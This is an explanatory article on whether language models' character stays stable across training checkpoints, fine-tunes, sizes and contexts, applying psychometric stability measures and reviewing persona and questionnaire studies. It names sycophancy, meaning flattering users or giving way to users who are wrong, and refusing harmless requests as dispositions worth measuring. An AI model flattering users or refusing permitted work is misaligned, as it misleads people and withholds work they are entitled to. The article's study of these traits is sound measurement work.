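# How stable is a language model's character across training checkpoints, fine-tunes and model sizes?

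## What it means for a model's character to be stable

Language models that work as assistants differ in manner as well as in skill. Some agree with users who have the facts wrong, some hedge every answer, and some write a page when a line would do. A tendency of this kind that shows up across many different prompts is called a disposition, or trait. A model's character is the whole profile of dispositions it shows when no one has told it to play a role.

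Developers change their models all the time. Each round of training alters the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes, and may change the model's character too. This matters because testers examine one version of a model and the public often uses another. If traits like flattery or recklessness carry over between versions, an old test is still evidence about a new model; otherwise, someone has to test again. Psychologists have spent decades on a similar question about people, and many attempts to answer it for models borrow their methods.

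### The life of a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text but does not yet reliably behave as an assistant.

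Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model on example answers of the kind an assistant should give. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better to train the model to favor answers like that one. DPO, PPO and SimPO are methods for doing this. Picking the better answer also means picking a tone, so much of the manner users later notice probably comes from this stage.

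A model line branches into different versions after release, as the models tested in *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) illustrate. Meta's Llama 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each as a base model and as a chat version. The French company Mistral released a 7-billion-weight base model and then two instruction-following versions, and another team used DPO to make an assistant called Zephyr from the same base. OpenAI offered two versions of GPT-3.5, released a few months apart. One family name can cover a dozen sets of weights, so anyone who claims that "the model's character is stable" needs to specify which sets they are comparing.

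### Traits and personas

The Big Five is the list of traits that personality psychologists use most. Extraversion runs from talkative and assertive to silent and reserved. Agreeableness runs from kind and trusting to hostile and selfish, and conscientiousness from organized and thorough to careless. Neuroticism covers nervousness and moodiness, and openness to experience covers imagination and curiosity.

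Psychologists identified these five traits statistically, by looking for descriptions that go together across people. A model's answers may not cluster the same way. The list also has no separate trait for several dispositions that matter in an assistant, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests.

A persona is a character that a model expresses, whether by default, on instruction or through training. Telling a model to answer as Gandalf will change its answers to a values questionnaire, and no one would count that as instability. It is harder to decide whether a change counts as instability when nobody asked for it.

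### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean several things that need not occur together. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* (Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues, 2016) measured most of these kinds of stability in one group of 234 Spanish schoolchildren, who filled in the same 150-item Big Five questionnaire at age 12 and again at 15.

**Structural consistency** comes first, because the other kinds depend on it. It means that the questions or behaviors that make up a trait still go together in the same way. Suppose a flattery score averages three behaviors: praising weak essays, giving way when a user disputes a correct answer, and endorsing bad plans. If the models that do one of these also do the others, the average makes sense. Now suppose a round of training cures the essay praise and leaves the rest alone. The average falls, but it no longer measures one thing,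 and comparing it with the old average is close to meaningless. Psychologists check for this with factor analysis, which gives every item a loading, i.e. the strength of its tie to the trait. With loadings a at the first measurement and b at the second, the congruence coefficient is

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²)

and a value of 1 means the same pattern of loadings. By the conventions that Ibáñez and colleagues followed, 0.85 beats 95% of matches with random data and about 0.90 counts as a clear replication. Four of their traits came out between 0.91 and 0.94. Openness reached only 0.85, so its other stability figures deserve a little more suspicion.

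**Rank-order stability** is whether individuals keep their order on a trait. The measure is a correlation across individuals between the first scores and the second. When only the order matters, Spearman's version will do:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the change in an individual's rank and n the number of individuals. Take four invented models that flatter users in 10, 20, 30 and 40% of test conversations. After an update the rates are 25, 30, 35 and 50%. No model has changed places, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. Most human studies correlate the scores themselves instead of the ranks (Pearson's r), which gives 0.96 here because the gaps between the models have changed.

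**Mean-level change** is how far the average moves. The four models averaged 25% before and 35% after, a rise of 10 points. To compare traits with different scales, psychologists divide the change by the spread of the scores:

d = (M₂ − M₁) / SD

with SD the pooled standard deviation of the two measurements (this d, Cohen's d, has nothing to do with the d in Spearman's formula). For the four models it is 0.84. So a group with perfect rank-order stability has moved, on average, about as far toward flattery as the Spanish children moved away from conscientiousness, where d was −0.81. Anyone who saw only the correlation would think nothing had happened.

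In real data too, a trait's average can shift while people partly keep their rank order. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students from their first year to their sixth. Agreeableness had the lowest rank-order stability of the five traits, 0.50, and its average rose by 0.72 standard deviations. Openness had the highest, 0.62, and its average barely changed.

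**Ipsative stability** concerns one individual at a time: do its traits keep their order relative to each other? The correlation now runs across traits within the individual. With k traits, x₁ and x₂ the scores on a trait at the two times, and m and s the mean and standard deviation of the whole profile at each time,

Q = Σ(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂) / (k · s₁ · s₂)

Suppose one of the four models has five traits that rank 1-2-3-4-5 before the update and 2-1-3-5-4 after it. Four ranks have moved by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Among the Spanish children, Q averaged 0.49, with a median of 0.58. It was negative for 6.4% of them, meaning their profiles were closer to reversed than preserved.

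A uniform rise doesn't change the correlation Q, so if every undesirable tendency in a model goes up by 20 points, its ipsative stability is still a perfect 1. Psychologists therefore also compute a set of distances between the two profiles. The sum of squared differences, D² = Σ(x₁ − x₂)², reflects changes in the profile's level, spread and shape. Centering each profile on its own mean removes the level, and then standardizing it removes the spread. The remaining distance reflects only shape, and *Are Some People More Consistent?* (Wright and Jackson, 2022) gives its square as exactly 2(1 − Q).

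Wright and Jackson also sort most of these concepts by whether change is absolute or relative, and whether it is measured in a population or an individual. Mean-level change is absolute change in a population, rank-order stability is relative stability within a population, and ipsative stability is relative stability within an individual. Developers often most want to know about the remaining combination, absolute change in an individual, such as whether a fine-tune made a particular model more flattering.

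### How stable people are

The classic figures come from *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000), which pooled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. For tests taken 6.7 years apart, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and it leveled off at about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

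*Personality Stability and Change (2022)* updated earlier findings with studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people for rank order and 242,542 for average levels. Stability again rose through early life, but there was little sign of a further rise after 25. Narrow traits were less stable than broad ones, which is relevant to models because the traits tested in them are often as narrow as flattery. Psychologists also disagree about whether stability drops in old age. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) used two representative panels to examine how much the answer depends on choices of method.

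A stability coefficient is hard to interpret without the interval between measurements, because the length of that interval can change it a lot. Among the medical students, the correlations averaged 0.68 over the first three years and 0.69 over the next three, but 0.56 over all six.

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combines eight panel studies with 166,971 participants to give the newest large estimate of how people's average trait levels change with age. Between the ages of 15 and 90, extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rises by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. The year-to-year changes in conscientiousness, added up regardless of direction, total 1.91 standard deviations, about four times the net change. Some of that total must be estimation error, because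 errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Still, a model's disposition could also rise and fall between two training checkpoints that look alike.

Adults are moderately stable, with a benchmark of about 0.5 to 0.75 over several years and slow drifts in the average. If human and model scores meant the same thing, a model that scored 0.6 would not obviously be more erratic than a person.

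### Choosing what counts as an individual and as time

Researchers who test whether a model's character is stable have to decide what counts as the model and whether time has passed between two tests. Psychologists seldom have to make such decisions about people, but with models they can determine the result.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, object to treating a model as an individual. In their view, a model contains many perspectives, and any prompt, even the choice of language, brings one of them out. They still needed participants to compute the statistics psychologists use, so they put the answer options in 50 random orders and treated each order as one participant. By this measure, the importance ChatGPT gave to power shifted by 5.86 standard deviations when the questions came as C++ code instead of chat, compared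 with 0.53 for the largest shift they took from human studies.

That comparison is weak because the standard deviation among people reflects how much people differ, while the standard deviation among 50 shufflings of one questionnaire reflects only how much the shuffling matters. If shuffling matters little, an ordinary change will look very large when measured in those standard deviations. The objection to the "individual" still holds, though. If a trait score depends heavily on incidental features of the prompt, there may be no character for training to preserve or destroy. Experiments can measure how heavily the score depends on those features.

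In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač and colleagues instead treated the fictional characters and real people a model played as the individuals, and used a change of conversation topic in place of the passage of time. They point out that this favors the models, since switching from chess to poetry is a smaller change than eight years of growing up. A score below the human one is therefore informative, but a score above it is very weak evidence that a model is more stable than people.

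For questions about training, the natural individual is a set of weights, and the natural equivalent of time is change to those weights. But there is no agreed unit for that change. Researchers could count training steps, words of text, fine-tuning examples or months between releases, and a few hundred well-chosen examples may change a disposition more than a long stretch of pretraining. Roberts and DelVecchio could hold their interval at 6.7 years, but without an agreed unit, nobody can hold the interval constant for a model.

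The things people compare also differ in how much the two models have in common:

| Comparison | What the two models share | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of one training run | The later weights grew out of the earlier ones | One person at two ages |
| A base model and its fine-tune | The same starting weights | One person before and after schooling |
| Two fine-tunes of one base model | The same starting weights, then separate training | None, since people do not split in two |
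| Two sizes in one family | Much the same text and training recipe | Siblings |
| Two releases under one brand | Sometimes weights, sometimes only the developer | Sometimes one person, sometimes a successor in the same job |

The term "stability" is most misleading when comparing model sizes. The 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 learned from the same two trillion tokens (pieces of words), but neither is an earlier stage of the other. If they turn out equally prone to flattery, the same training has produced a similar trait in two separate models, and no trait has persisted from one to the other. Such a resemblance is still useful to know about, for example when testing a small model in place of a large one.

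### Noise

Give one model the same test twice and the scores will differ. Models choose their words partly at random. The phrasing of the questions and the order of the answer options add variation of their own, and so does the judge, which is often another language model. Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when nothing about the model has changed. As a number, it is the share of the variation between individuals that is real:

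reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Noise that is independent from one measurement to the next pulls correlations toward zero. It adds to the variation in each set of scores and contributes nothing to what the two sets have in common. The expected result is

r observed = r true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two measurements of a trait each have a reliability of 0.6, the square root of the product of their reliabilities is also 0.6. The expected correlation between them is therefore only 0.6, even if the trait has not changed at all. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.55 with such a test may well report substantial drift, although the result indicates close to perfect stability.

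The usual correction rearranges the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the Spanish study, the openness scale had reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.81, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how well a scale's questions agree with each other. Conscientiousness had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.91. The correction raises the retest correlation from 0.49 to 0.68 for openness, but only from 0.45 to 0.51 for conscientiousness, so openness now looks more stable, though the two traits looked about equally stable before. Wright and colleagues made a related correction to changes in average levels. They divided each standardized effect by the square root of alpha, because noise widens the spread in the denominator and makes a real change look smaller.

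The correction can produce impossible values. At a reliability of 0.6, it turns an observed correlation of 0.65 into 1.08. Dividing by the reliability also magnifies the sampling error along with the estimate. The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. If both tests use the same oddly worded prompts, or the same judge with the same bias, their errors will be correlated and the trait will look more stable than it is.

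A test's reliability depends on how much the tested models differ, as well as on the test itself. Suppose four models truly flatter in 10, 20, 30 and 40% of cases, and a tester runs 200 prompts on each. Chance moves each measured rate by about three points, which is small compared with the differences between the models, so the reliability is around 0.95. If the true rates are 20, 21, 22 and 23%, the same 200 prompts give a reliability of about 0.17, and the models' order will change from one run to the next. Models that are very similar can therefore have poor rank-order stability even when none of them has changed.

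For a single model there is a more direct check, which Ibáñez and colleagues applied to each child. The reliable change index divides the difference between two scores by the standard error of that difference:

RC = (X₂ − X₁) / SE of the difference

An index beyond about ±1.96 is unlikely to be noise. By this test, 33% of the children had become less conscientious, 2% had become more so, and the remaining 65% had changed too little to distinguish from noise. If a model's rate of flattery rises from 10% to 25%, the index is about 4 with 200 prompts per test, but only 1.3 with 20.

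A change that is not statistically significant is easily misread as stability. In the same study, only about 10% of the children showed a significant change in their profile, although the average Q was a modest 0.49. With only five scores per child, a change is hard to detect.

Correcting for noise does not improve validity, which is whether a measurement captures the trait it claims to. A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. When Kovač and colleagues compared the stability of different models, they included only models that could be steered toward particular values, because a model that gives the same reply to every question would score as highly stable. The main evidence for validity is that scores predict behavior. For example, models that score high on a flattery questionnaire should flatter more in conversation. Without that link, stable scores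 may reflect only a consistent way of answering questionnaires.

### Few models

Longitudinal studies of people have hundreds or thousands of participants, but studies of models may have only ten models, which makes their correlations imprecise. Fisher's formula, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), converts a correlation r to a value z with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.7 and ten models, z is 0.87 and the 95% margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.74. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92, a range that includes both almost no stability and more stability than middle-aged adults show.

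With four models and the same r of 0.7, the interval runs from −0.80 to 0.99. Even the perfect ordering in the flattery example would occur by chance one time in 24. With the 234 Spanish children, by contrast, the interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from 0.34 to 0.55. About a hundred models would be needed to narrow the interval around 0.7 to between 0.58 and 0.79.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because the formula treats the models as independent. Ten models that include four fine-tunes of one base model and three sizes from another family provide less information than ten unrelated models. Adding prompts reduces the noise in each model's score but doesn't make up for having too few models.

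Ipsative correlations have the same problem when they cover only a few traits. With five traits, one in 15 random orderings gives a correlation of 0.8 or higher.

### The shared profile

Another weakness of ipsative stability may be the most serious one for assistants. Nearly all assistants score high on the same traits and low on the same traits, because developers train them to be similarly helpful, polite and careful. This shared profile makes any two assistants look alike, even unrelated ones.

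In the earlier example, an update changed the ranking of a model's five traits from 1-2-3-4-5 to 2-1-3-5-4, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.8. If a rival company's model ranks the traits 1-2-3-5-4, its correlation with the original ranking is 0.9. The rival is then closer to the original model than the updated model is, so the 0.8 is no evidence that anything specific to the original model has lasted.

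People have a common profile too. Wright and Jackson, who tracked profile correlations in 21,616 people, suggest that over long intervals a person's consistency may fall only to the level that typical profiles produce. They also warn that the way traits are coded nearly always changes the correlation. If almost everyone is low on neuroticism and high on the other traits, scoring neuroticism gives nearly every profile the same deep dip, which raises the correlations. Scoring the trait as emotional stability removes the dip. They therefore advise against comparing raw profile correlations from different datasets, which would include comparing a model's 0.8 with a child's 0.49.

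One remedy is to subtract the average score on each trait, taken across many models, before correlating. Suppose the average assistant scores 90, 85, 70, 55 and 15 on five traits, one model scores 92, 84, 72, 53 and 14, and an unrelated model scores 88, 87, 68, 58 and 16. The two models' raw profiles correlate at 0.99. After the averages are subtracted, they correlate at −0.99, because one model tends to score below average on the traits where the other scores above it.

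But the scores left in that example after removing the shared profile are only one to three points, and with 200 prompts per trait, chance alone moves a score by two to three and a half points. Removing the shared profile takes away most of the signal but leaves the noise. It is therefore safer to report how closely a model matches its earlier self alongside how closely it matches other developers' models on the same traits, with the same prompts and coding. If the first number is no higher than the second, the data provide no evidence of a character beyond the one assistants generally share.

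## Repeating a questionnaire on an unchanged model

A change in a score after training is evidence of drift only if it is larger than the changes the same test produces with no training at all. To find out how large those are, a researcher has to test one fixed set of weights repeatedly. A model's score on one run of a test is

y = μ + κ + ε

where μ is the model's average level across contexts, κ is the shift that comes with the particular context, such as a conversation topic or a language, and ε is random error. Training that alters a disposition changes μ. But a single test before training and a single test after it can also differ in κ and ε, and the difference between the two scores looks the same whichever term caused it.

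### Two sessions, five days apart

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 a set of questionnaires with 21 scales in December 2022 and again five days later. In June 2024, at a reviewer's request, they did the same with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The prompt asked each model to pretend to be a human, and the settings stayed the same.

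Waiting five days between sessions has no effect on a model with fixed weights and no record of the first session, whereas a person might forget their first answers or be in a worse mood. The study therefore measured random variation, plus any change a company made to its service without announcing it (the researchers report no updates between sessions).

Their main statistic was the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's individual questions match between sessions. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. The correlation was at least fair on 17 of the 21 scales for Llama 3 and 16 for GPT-4o, but on only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. Most models repeated their answers well on the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), a 60-question test with short self-descriptions, but less well on the HEXACO-100, which asks about everyday habits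 such as cleaning one's office.

A model's trait score can be more or less stable than its individual answers. GPT-4's answers on conscientiousness in the BFI-2 had an intraclass correlation of zero, yet their average was 3.67 both times because the answers that rose offset those that fell. On private self-consciousness, the habit of attending to one's own thoughts and feelings, GPT-4's correlation was 0.88, which counts as good, but its total moved by eight points on a 27-point scale, or 1.7 human standard deviations.

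With two sessions, the difference between the two scores is √2 times their standard deviation, so how far each trait moved can be calculated from the published figures. Across the seven models and five BFI-2 traits, the average change was 0.23 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.3 human standard deviations. Gemini's conscientiousness changed by 0.75 points, or about one human standard deviation, which is twice as much as it rises in people between the ages of 15 and 90.

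The same figures also give a rough estimate of each scale's reliability across the seven models. The reliability of a single session is about 0.84 for extraversion and 0.74 for agreeableness, but only 0.47 for openness, 0.33 for conscientiousness and 0.24 for neuroticism. Testing the seven unchanged models twice on neuroticism should therefore give two sets of scores that correlate at only about 0.24, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

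More repetitions give a better estimate of the noise. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in December 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the condition without a persona, each model filled in a 12-question ADHD symptom scale, scored from 0 to 36, in 50 separate conversations. The standard deviation across conversations was 0.88 points for Claude and 6.28 for DeepSeek. By the reliable change index, a single retest would have to differ from the first test by about 2.4 points to count as a change in Claude, and by about 17 points, nearly half the scale, in DeepSeek. Averaging 50 runs before training and 50 after would lower those thresholds to about 0.35 and 2.5 points.

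Dealing with random variation therefore takes little effort, provided that researchers measure it separately for each model. The variation may also be smaller on ordinary personality tests than on a symptom scale like this one, since *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that models' personality traits were more stable than their symptom scores.

### After a conversation about chess

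Kovač and colleagues, who brought rank-order and ipsative stability to the study of language models, put a conversation before the questionnaire. They tested 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. A fixed opening message set one of five topics: a grammar check, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or a chess game. A second copy of the model played the user, and the two exchanged three messages. The researchers then asked a question from a 40-item questionnaire on ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They asked each question separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence the next.

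To measure rank-order stability, each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and, in another round, 50 real people such as Marilyn Monroe and Gandhi. A stable model that scores higher on benevolence as Gandalf than as Sauron after a joke should also do so after a chess game. The correlation is therefore calculated across personas played by one model, and it doesn't show whether different models keep their order relative to each other.

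The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 on the fictional characters and 0.50 on the real people. The two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15 on the fictional characters. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues took figures from two studies of people's values, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Every model scored below both figures, even though the comparison favors the models.

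The models did better without a persona, as measured by the ipsative stability of their ten values across topics. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct again came first with 0.84, followed by a compressed copy of it (0.82) and Qwen-72B (0.73). The ipsative figures from the same human studies were 0.66 for the children and 0.59 for the adults. Several models scored higher than both groups, but this is only weak evidence of a stable character. Training as an assistant seems to help, since every instruction-tuned or chat model was more stable than its base model. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 rose from 0.17 to 0.47 with this training.

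The study reduced noise by taking the most probable answer option instead of drawing one at random and, in the tests without a persona, by keeping the options in the same order while the topic changed. The conversations still varied by chance. Because the study compared only conversations on different topics, the shortfall from a perfect 1 combines the effect of the topic with this chance variation.

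As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability on the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while its ipsative stability stayed about the same. Both could happen if all the characters drifted toward one profile. Each character's values could keep a similar order from one topic to the next, while the differences between characters such as Gandalf and Sauron became too small to rank. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the profiles converged, and suspect that training models as assistants is the cause.

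Stability in what the characters did varied with the task. It reached 0.68 for the time they set aside for religious practice and 0.31 for the coins they gave to beggars, but only 0.16 for whether they returned a lost bag. (The link between a character's stated benevolence and its donations was weak, below 0.3.)

The newest of these models is a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

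### Holding a persona for 18 turns

Newer models keep to an assigned persona well, at least when asked about it. In the second experiment in *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues told the same seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in the symptom scale, and three LLM judges without access to the persona instruction rated what it had written.

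The self-reports of the high-symptom personas barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.4. The judges' ratings of the same personas fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

A persona instruction in the prompt gives the model the right answers to the questionnaire, so the steady self-reports may show little more than that the model can still follow the instruction. The decline in the ratings could mean that the model acted the part less strongly, that the conversation moved on to subjects where symptoms seldom show, or that the judges became less accurate. The judges' agreement with each other fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, as the text they had to read grew longer. The researchers checked the judges against five psychologists and found an agreement of 0.95, but they used 20 short accounts of a workday rather than long conversations.

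With no persona, both measures were nearly flat. Self-reports went from 14.9 to 15.3 and ratings from 1.4 to 1.8, so the default character showed no sign of wearing off within 18 turns. However, the models' self-reports indicated far more symptoms than the judges found. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had already criticized research on models' personalities for relying on self-reports with little check against behavior.

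In the first experiment, the assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in self-reported scores, and differences between identical runs for about 7%. This split depends on the personas the researchers chose, so the low 7% doesn't by itself show that scores are stable. The low-symptom persona averaged 1.2 and the high-symptom one 29.0, and almost any noise would look small next to that gap. The standard deviations for each model are more useful to a developer who wants to detect a two-point shift in a default assistant.

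### Telling the model that it has lost its job

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried stronger contexts. They gave a Big Five questionnaire, with a maximum of 60 points per trait, to four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b) and two agent frameworks (AutoGen and CAMEL), software that has a model carry out tasks in several steps. Five repetitions under neutral conditions gave nearly the same scores. The researchers then told the model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or that it had just gone through one of six life events, and tested it again.

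Some of the shifts were large. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6, while its neuroticism rose by 11.6. A new relationship or a marriage raised Gemini's extraversion by up to 9.3 points. The repeated baselines hardly vary, so chance is unlikely to explain shifts this large.

It is less clear that these changes count as instability. A model has no job, so telling it "you have recently experienced job loss" is close to telling it to play someone unemployed. If it then answers more anxiously, it is arguably following the instruction. A conversation about chess contains no such instruction, so the much smaller disturbance in the study by Kovač and colleagues is a better test of unwanted change.

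The agent frameworks provide a cleaner result because both ran on GPT-4o-mini, with the same weights as the plain model. In several of the places, conscientiousness fell by about 2 points in plain GPT-4o-mini and by nearly 20 in AutoGen. The software around a model can evidently change how stable its answers are even when the weights stay the same. A company that updates the software and the weights together can't tell from a questionnaire which change affected the score.

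Yu and colleagues also set GPT-4o-mini's traits to low, medium or high before applying the contexts. They concluded that high settings reduce change and low settings increase it. The limits of the scale could produce much of that pattern, because scores near either end have little room to move except toward the middle. On the low setting, neuroticism averaged 13.5, close to the bottom, and a divorce raised it by about 6 points. On the high setting, it averaged 55.1 out of 60 and fell by 2.7.

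Their comparison with people deserves little weight. They give a coefficient of 0.071 for Claude after a divorce, close to the human 0.051, but they also describe Claude's conscientiousness and agreeableness as falling by more than 12 points each after the same event.

### The same questions in another language

Translating the questionnaire changes the context without asking the model to adopt a persona. In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave the BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese. Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, also answered in French. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report on the study, switching the language alone measurably changed the trait scores.

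The researchers ran every test 30 times, which cuts the random error in an average to less than a fifth of that in a single run. This helps distinguish the effect of language from chance. But a different score in Chinese could still come from the translation rather than the model's disposition, because a translated item may be easier to agree with than the original.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model gave the answers. Some of this information carries over between languages, but identifying the model was harder across languages than within one. Tests of drift should therefore keep the language fixed, or use several languages and report each separately.

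### Agreeing with everything

Even a perfectly repeatable score may have little to do with the trait it is named after. One reason is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose a model answers "agree", a 4 out of 5, to all 12 items of an extraversion scale, and half of them are reversed, like "I tend to be quiet". Scoring turns the six reversed answers into 2s, so the average is 3. The model looks like a moderately sociable person and will get the same score every time, although its answers contain no information about extraversion.

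The bias also distorts estimates of reliability. Write a model's answer to item i as

xᵢ = b + kᵢt + eᵢ

where t is the trait, b the tendency to agree, e random error, and k is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reversed one. Scoring multiplies each answer by its k. If b and t are unrelated, the covariance of two scored items across models is

cov = var(t) + kᵢkⱼ · var(b)

When two items point the same way, kᵢkⱼ is +1, and the bias makes the scale look more consistent than the trait alone would. When one item is normal and the other is reversed, kᵢkⱼ is −1. If models differ more in how readily they agree than in the trait itself, the two items will then correlate negatively, as if they measured opposite things.

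In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models a set of personality and risk-preference tests and compared the results with large human samples. Bias affected the models' answers more than traits did. A test's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of items for which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles come from the tests and are not properties of the models.

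That conclusion is well supported for the named traits, but it goes a little too far. A tendency to agree with any statement is also a disposition, and in an assistant it may matter more than extraversion. But it would take a separate test to show that a model that agrees with questionnaire items also gives in to users who are wrong.

Reversed items offer less protection against socially desirable answering. A model that describes itself flatteringly will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am sometimes rude", and both answers raise its agreeableness score. Models tend to describe themselves this way. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) reports that seven models scored higher than 70 people on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Bodroža and colleagues measured the tendency directly, with a scale of exaggerated claims about one's competence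 and virtue. Most of their models scored in the normal human range. Llama 3 scored 1.4 standard deviations above the human average on competence and 1.7 on virtue, and it also repeated its answers most consistently. A model that has learned one flattering way to describe itself could well give very consistent answers.

Desirable answering also pushes models toward the same scores, and that lowers reliability.

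### Do the Big Five exist in models?

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ask whether Big Five tests describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the factors behind the answers match the human ones. A test can meet one of these standards and fail another. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), for example, GPT-4 reproduced the known personality differences between Americans and South Koreans, but its ratings were too high and varied less than those of real people. Its answers also had lower structural validity, meaning that they fit the five-trait structure less well.

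Two of the questionnaires that Bodroža and colleagues gave to seven models, the BFI-2 and the HEXACO-100, include scales for extraversion and conscientiousness. If models have these traits, both questionnaires should rank the seven models in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between them is 0.07 for extraversion and 0.21 for conscientiousness. Mixtral scored slightly below the human average for extraversion on the BFI-2 and 2.3 standard deviations above it on the HEXACO-100, although its scores on each were fairly consistent between sessions. With seven models the true correlation could still be high (the interval around 0.07 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8), and the two extraversion scales aren't identical. But results like Mixtral's are a reason to distrust any claim about a model's extraversion that rests on one questionnaire.

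Where a trait lacks structural consistency, researchers can still track answers to single items or test narrow behaviors.

### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues make the best case that these tests can work, in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* reports that the team gave the models a 300-question Big Five inventory and a shorter one, using the same set of structured prompts for both. Earlier studies had often pasted a whole questionnaire into one prompt, which let each answer build on the ones before.

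The researchers then checked whether a model's extraversion scores on one test correlated more strongly with its extraversion scores on the other than with its scores on the other four traits. Larger, instruction-tuned models gave reliable results by such standards, while small models and base models were inconsistent. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* likewise describes reproducible answer patterns that differ between models as the field's most robust finding.

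By contrast, *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied significantly more than people's across repeated tests, and that rewording the questions changed the answers.

Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers allowed to vary. Serapio-García's team correlated one model's scores on two tests, and those scores varied because the prompts gave different contexts. A high correlation means that contexts that make the model answer like an extravert on one test also do so on the other. This is good evidence that the model can express extraversion coherently, but its score may still change whenever the context does. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models and found that traits explained little of the difference between them. A model could pass the first kind of check and fail the second.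 The second is more relevant to drift, which concerns whether two sets of weights differ when neither is given a persona.

### Separating noise, context and real change

The designs differ in which sources of variation they can tell apart:

| Study | What differed between tests | What the design can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Bodroža and colleagues | Only the session | Random variation, roughly, from two sessions |
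| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, no persona | Only the run | Random variation, for each model, from 50 runs |
| Kovač and colleagues | Conversation topic | Topic and chance wording of the chat, combined |
| Yu and colleagues | Described place or life event | Context, though partly as role-play |
| *Royal Society Open Science* study | Language | Language, combined with effects of translation |

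None of them can detect real change, because the weights stayed the same throughout. To do that, a researcher needs to test the model before and after training, in the same set of contexts, with several runs in each. With C contexts and R runs per context, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = √(2 · (σ²context / C + σ²random / (C · R)))

where σ²context covers only the shifts that are not the same before and after. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 3 points and random error one of 2. Five contexts with ten runs each can then detect a change of about 3.8 points. Doubling the number of runs hardly helps, because it brings the threshold down only to 3.76. Going from five contexts to 20 halves it to 1.9. If the model reacts to every context exactly as it did before training, the context term disappears, and the original 50 runs can detect a change of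 0.8 points.

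## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

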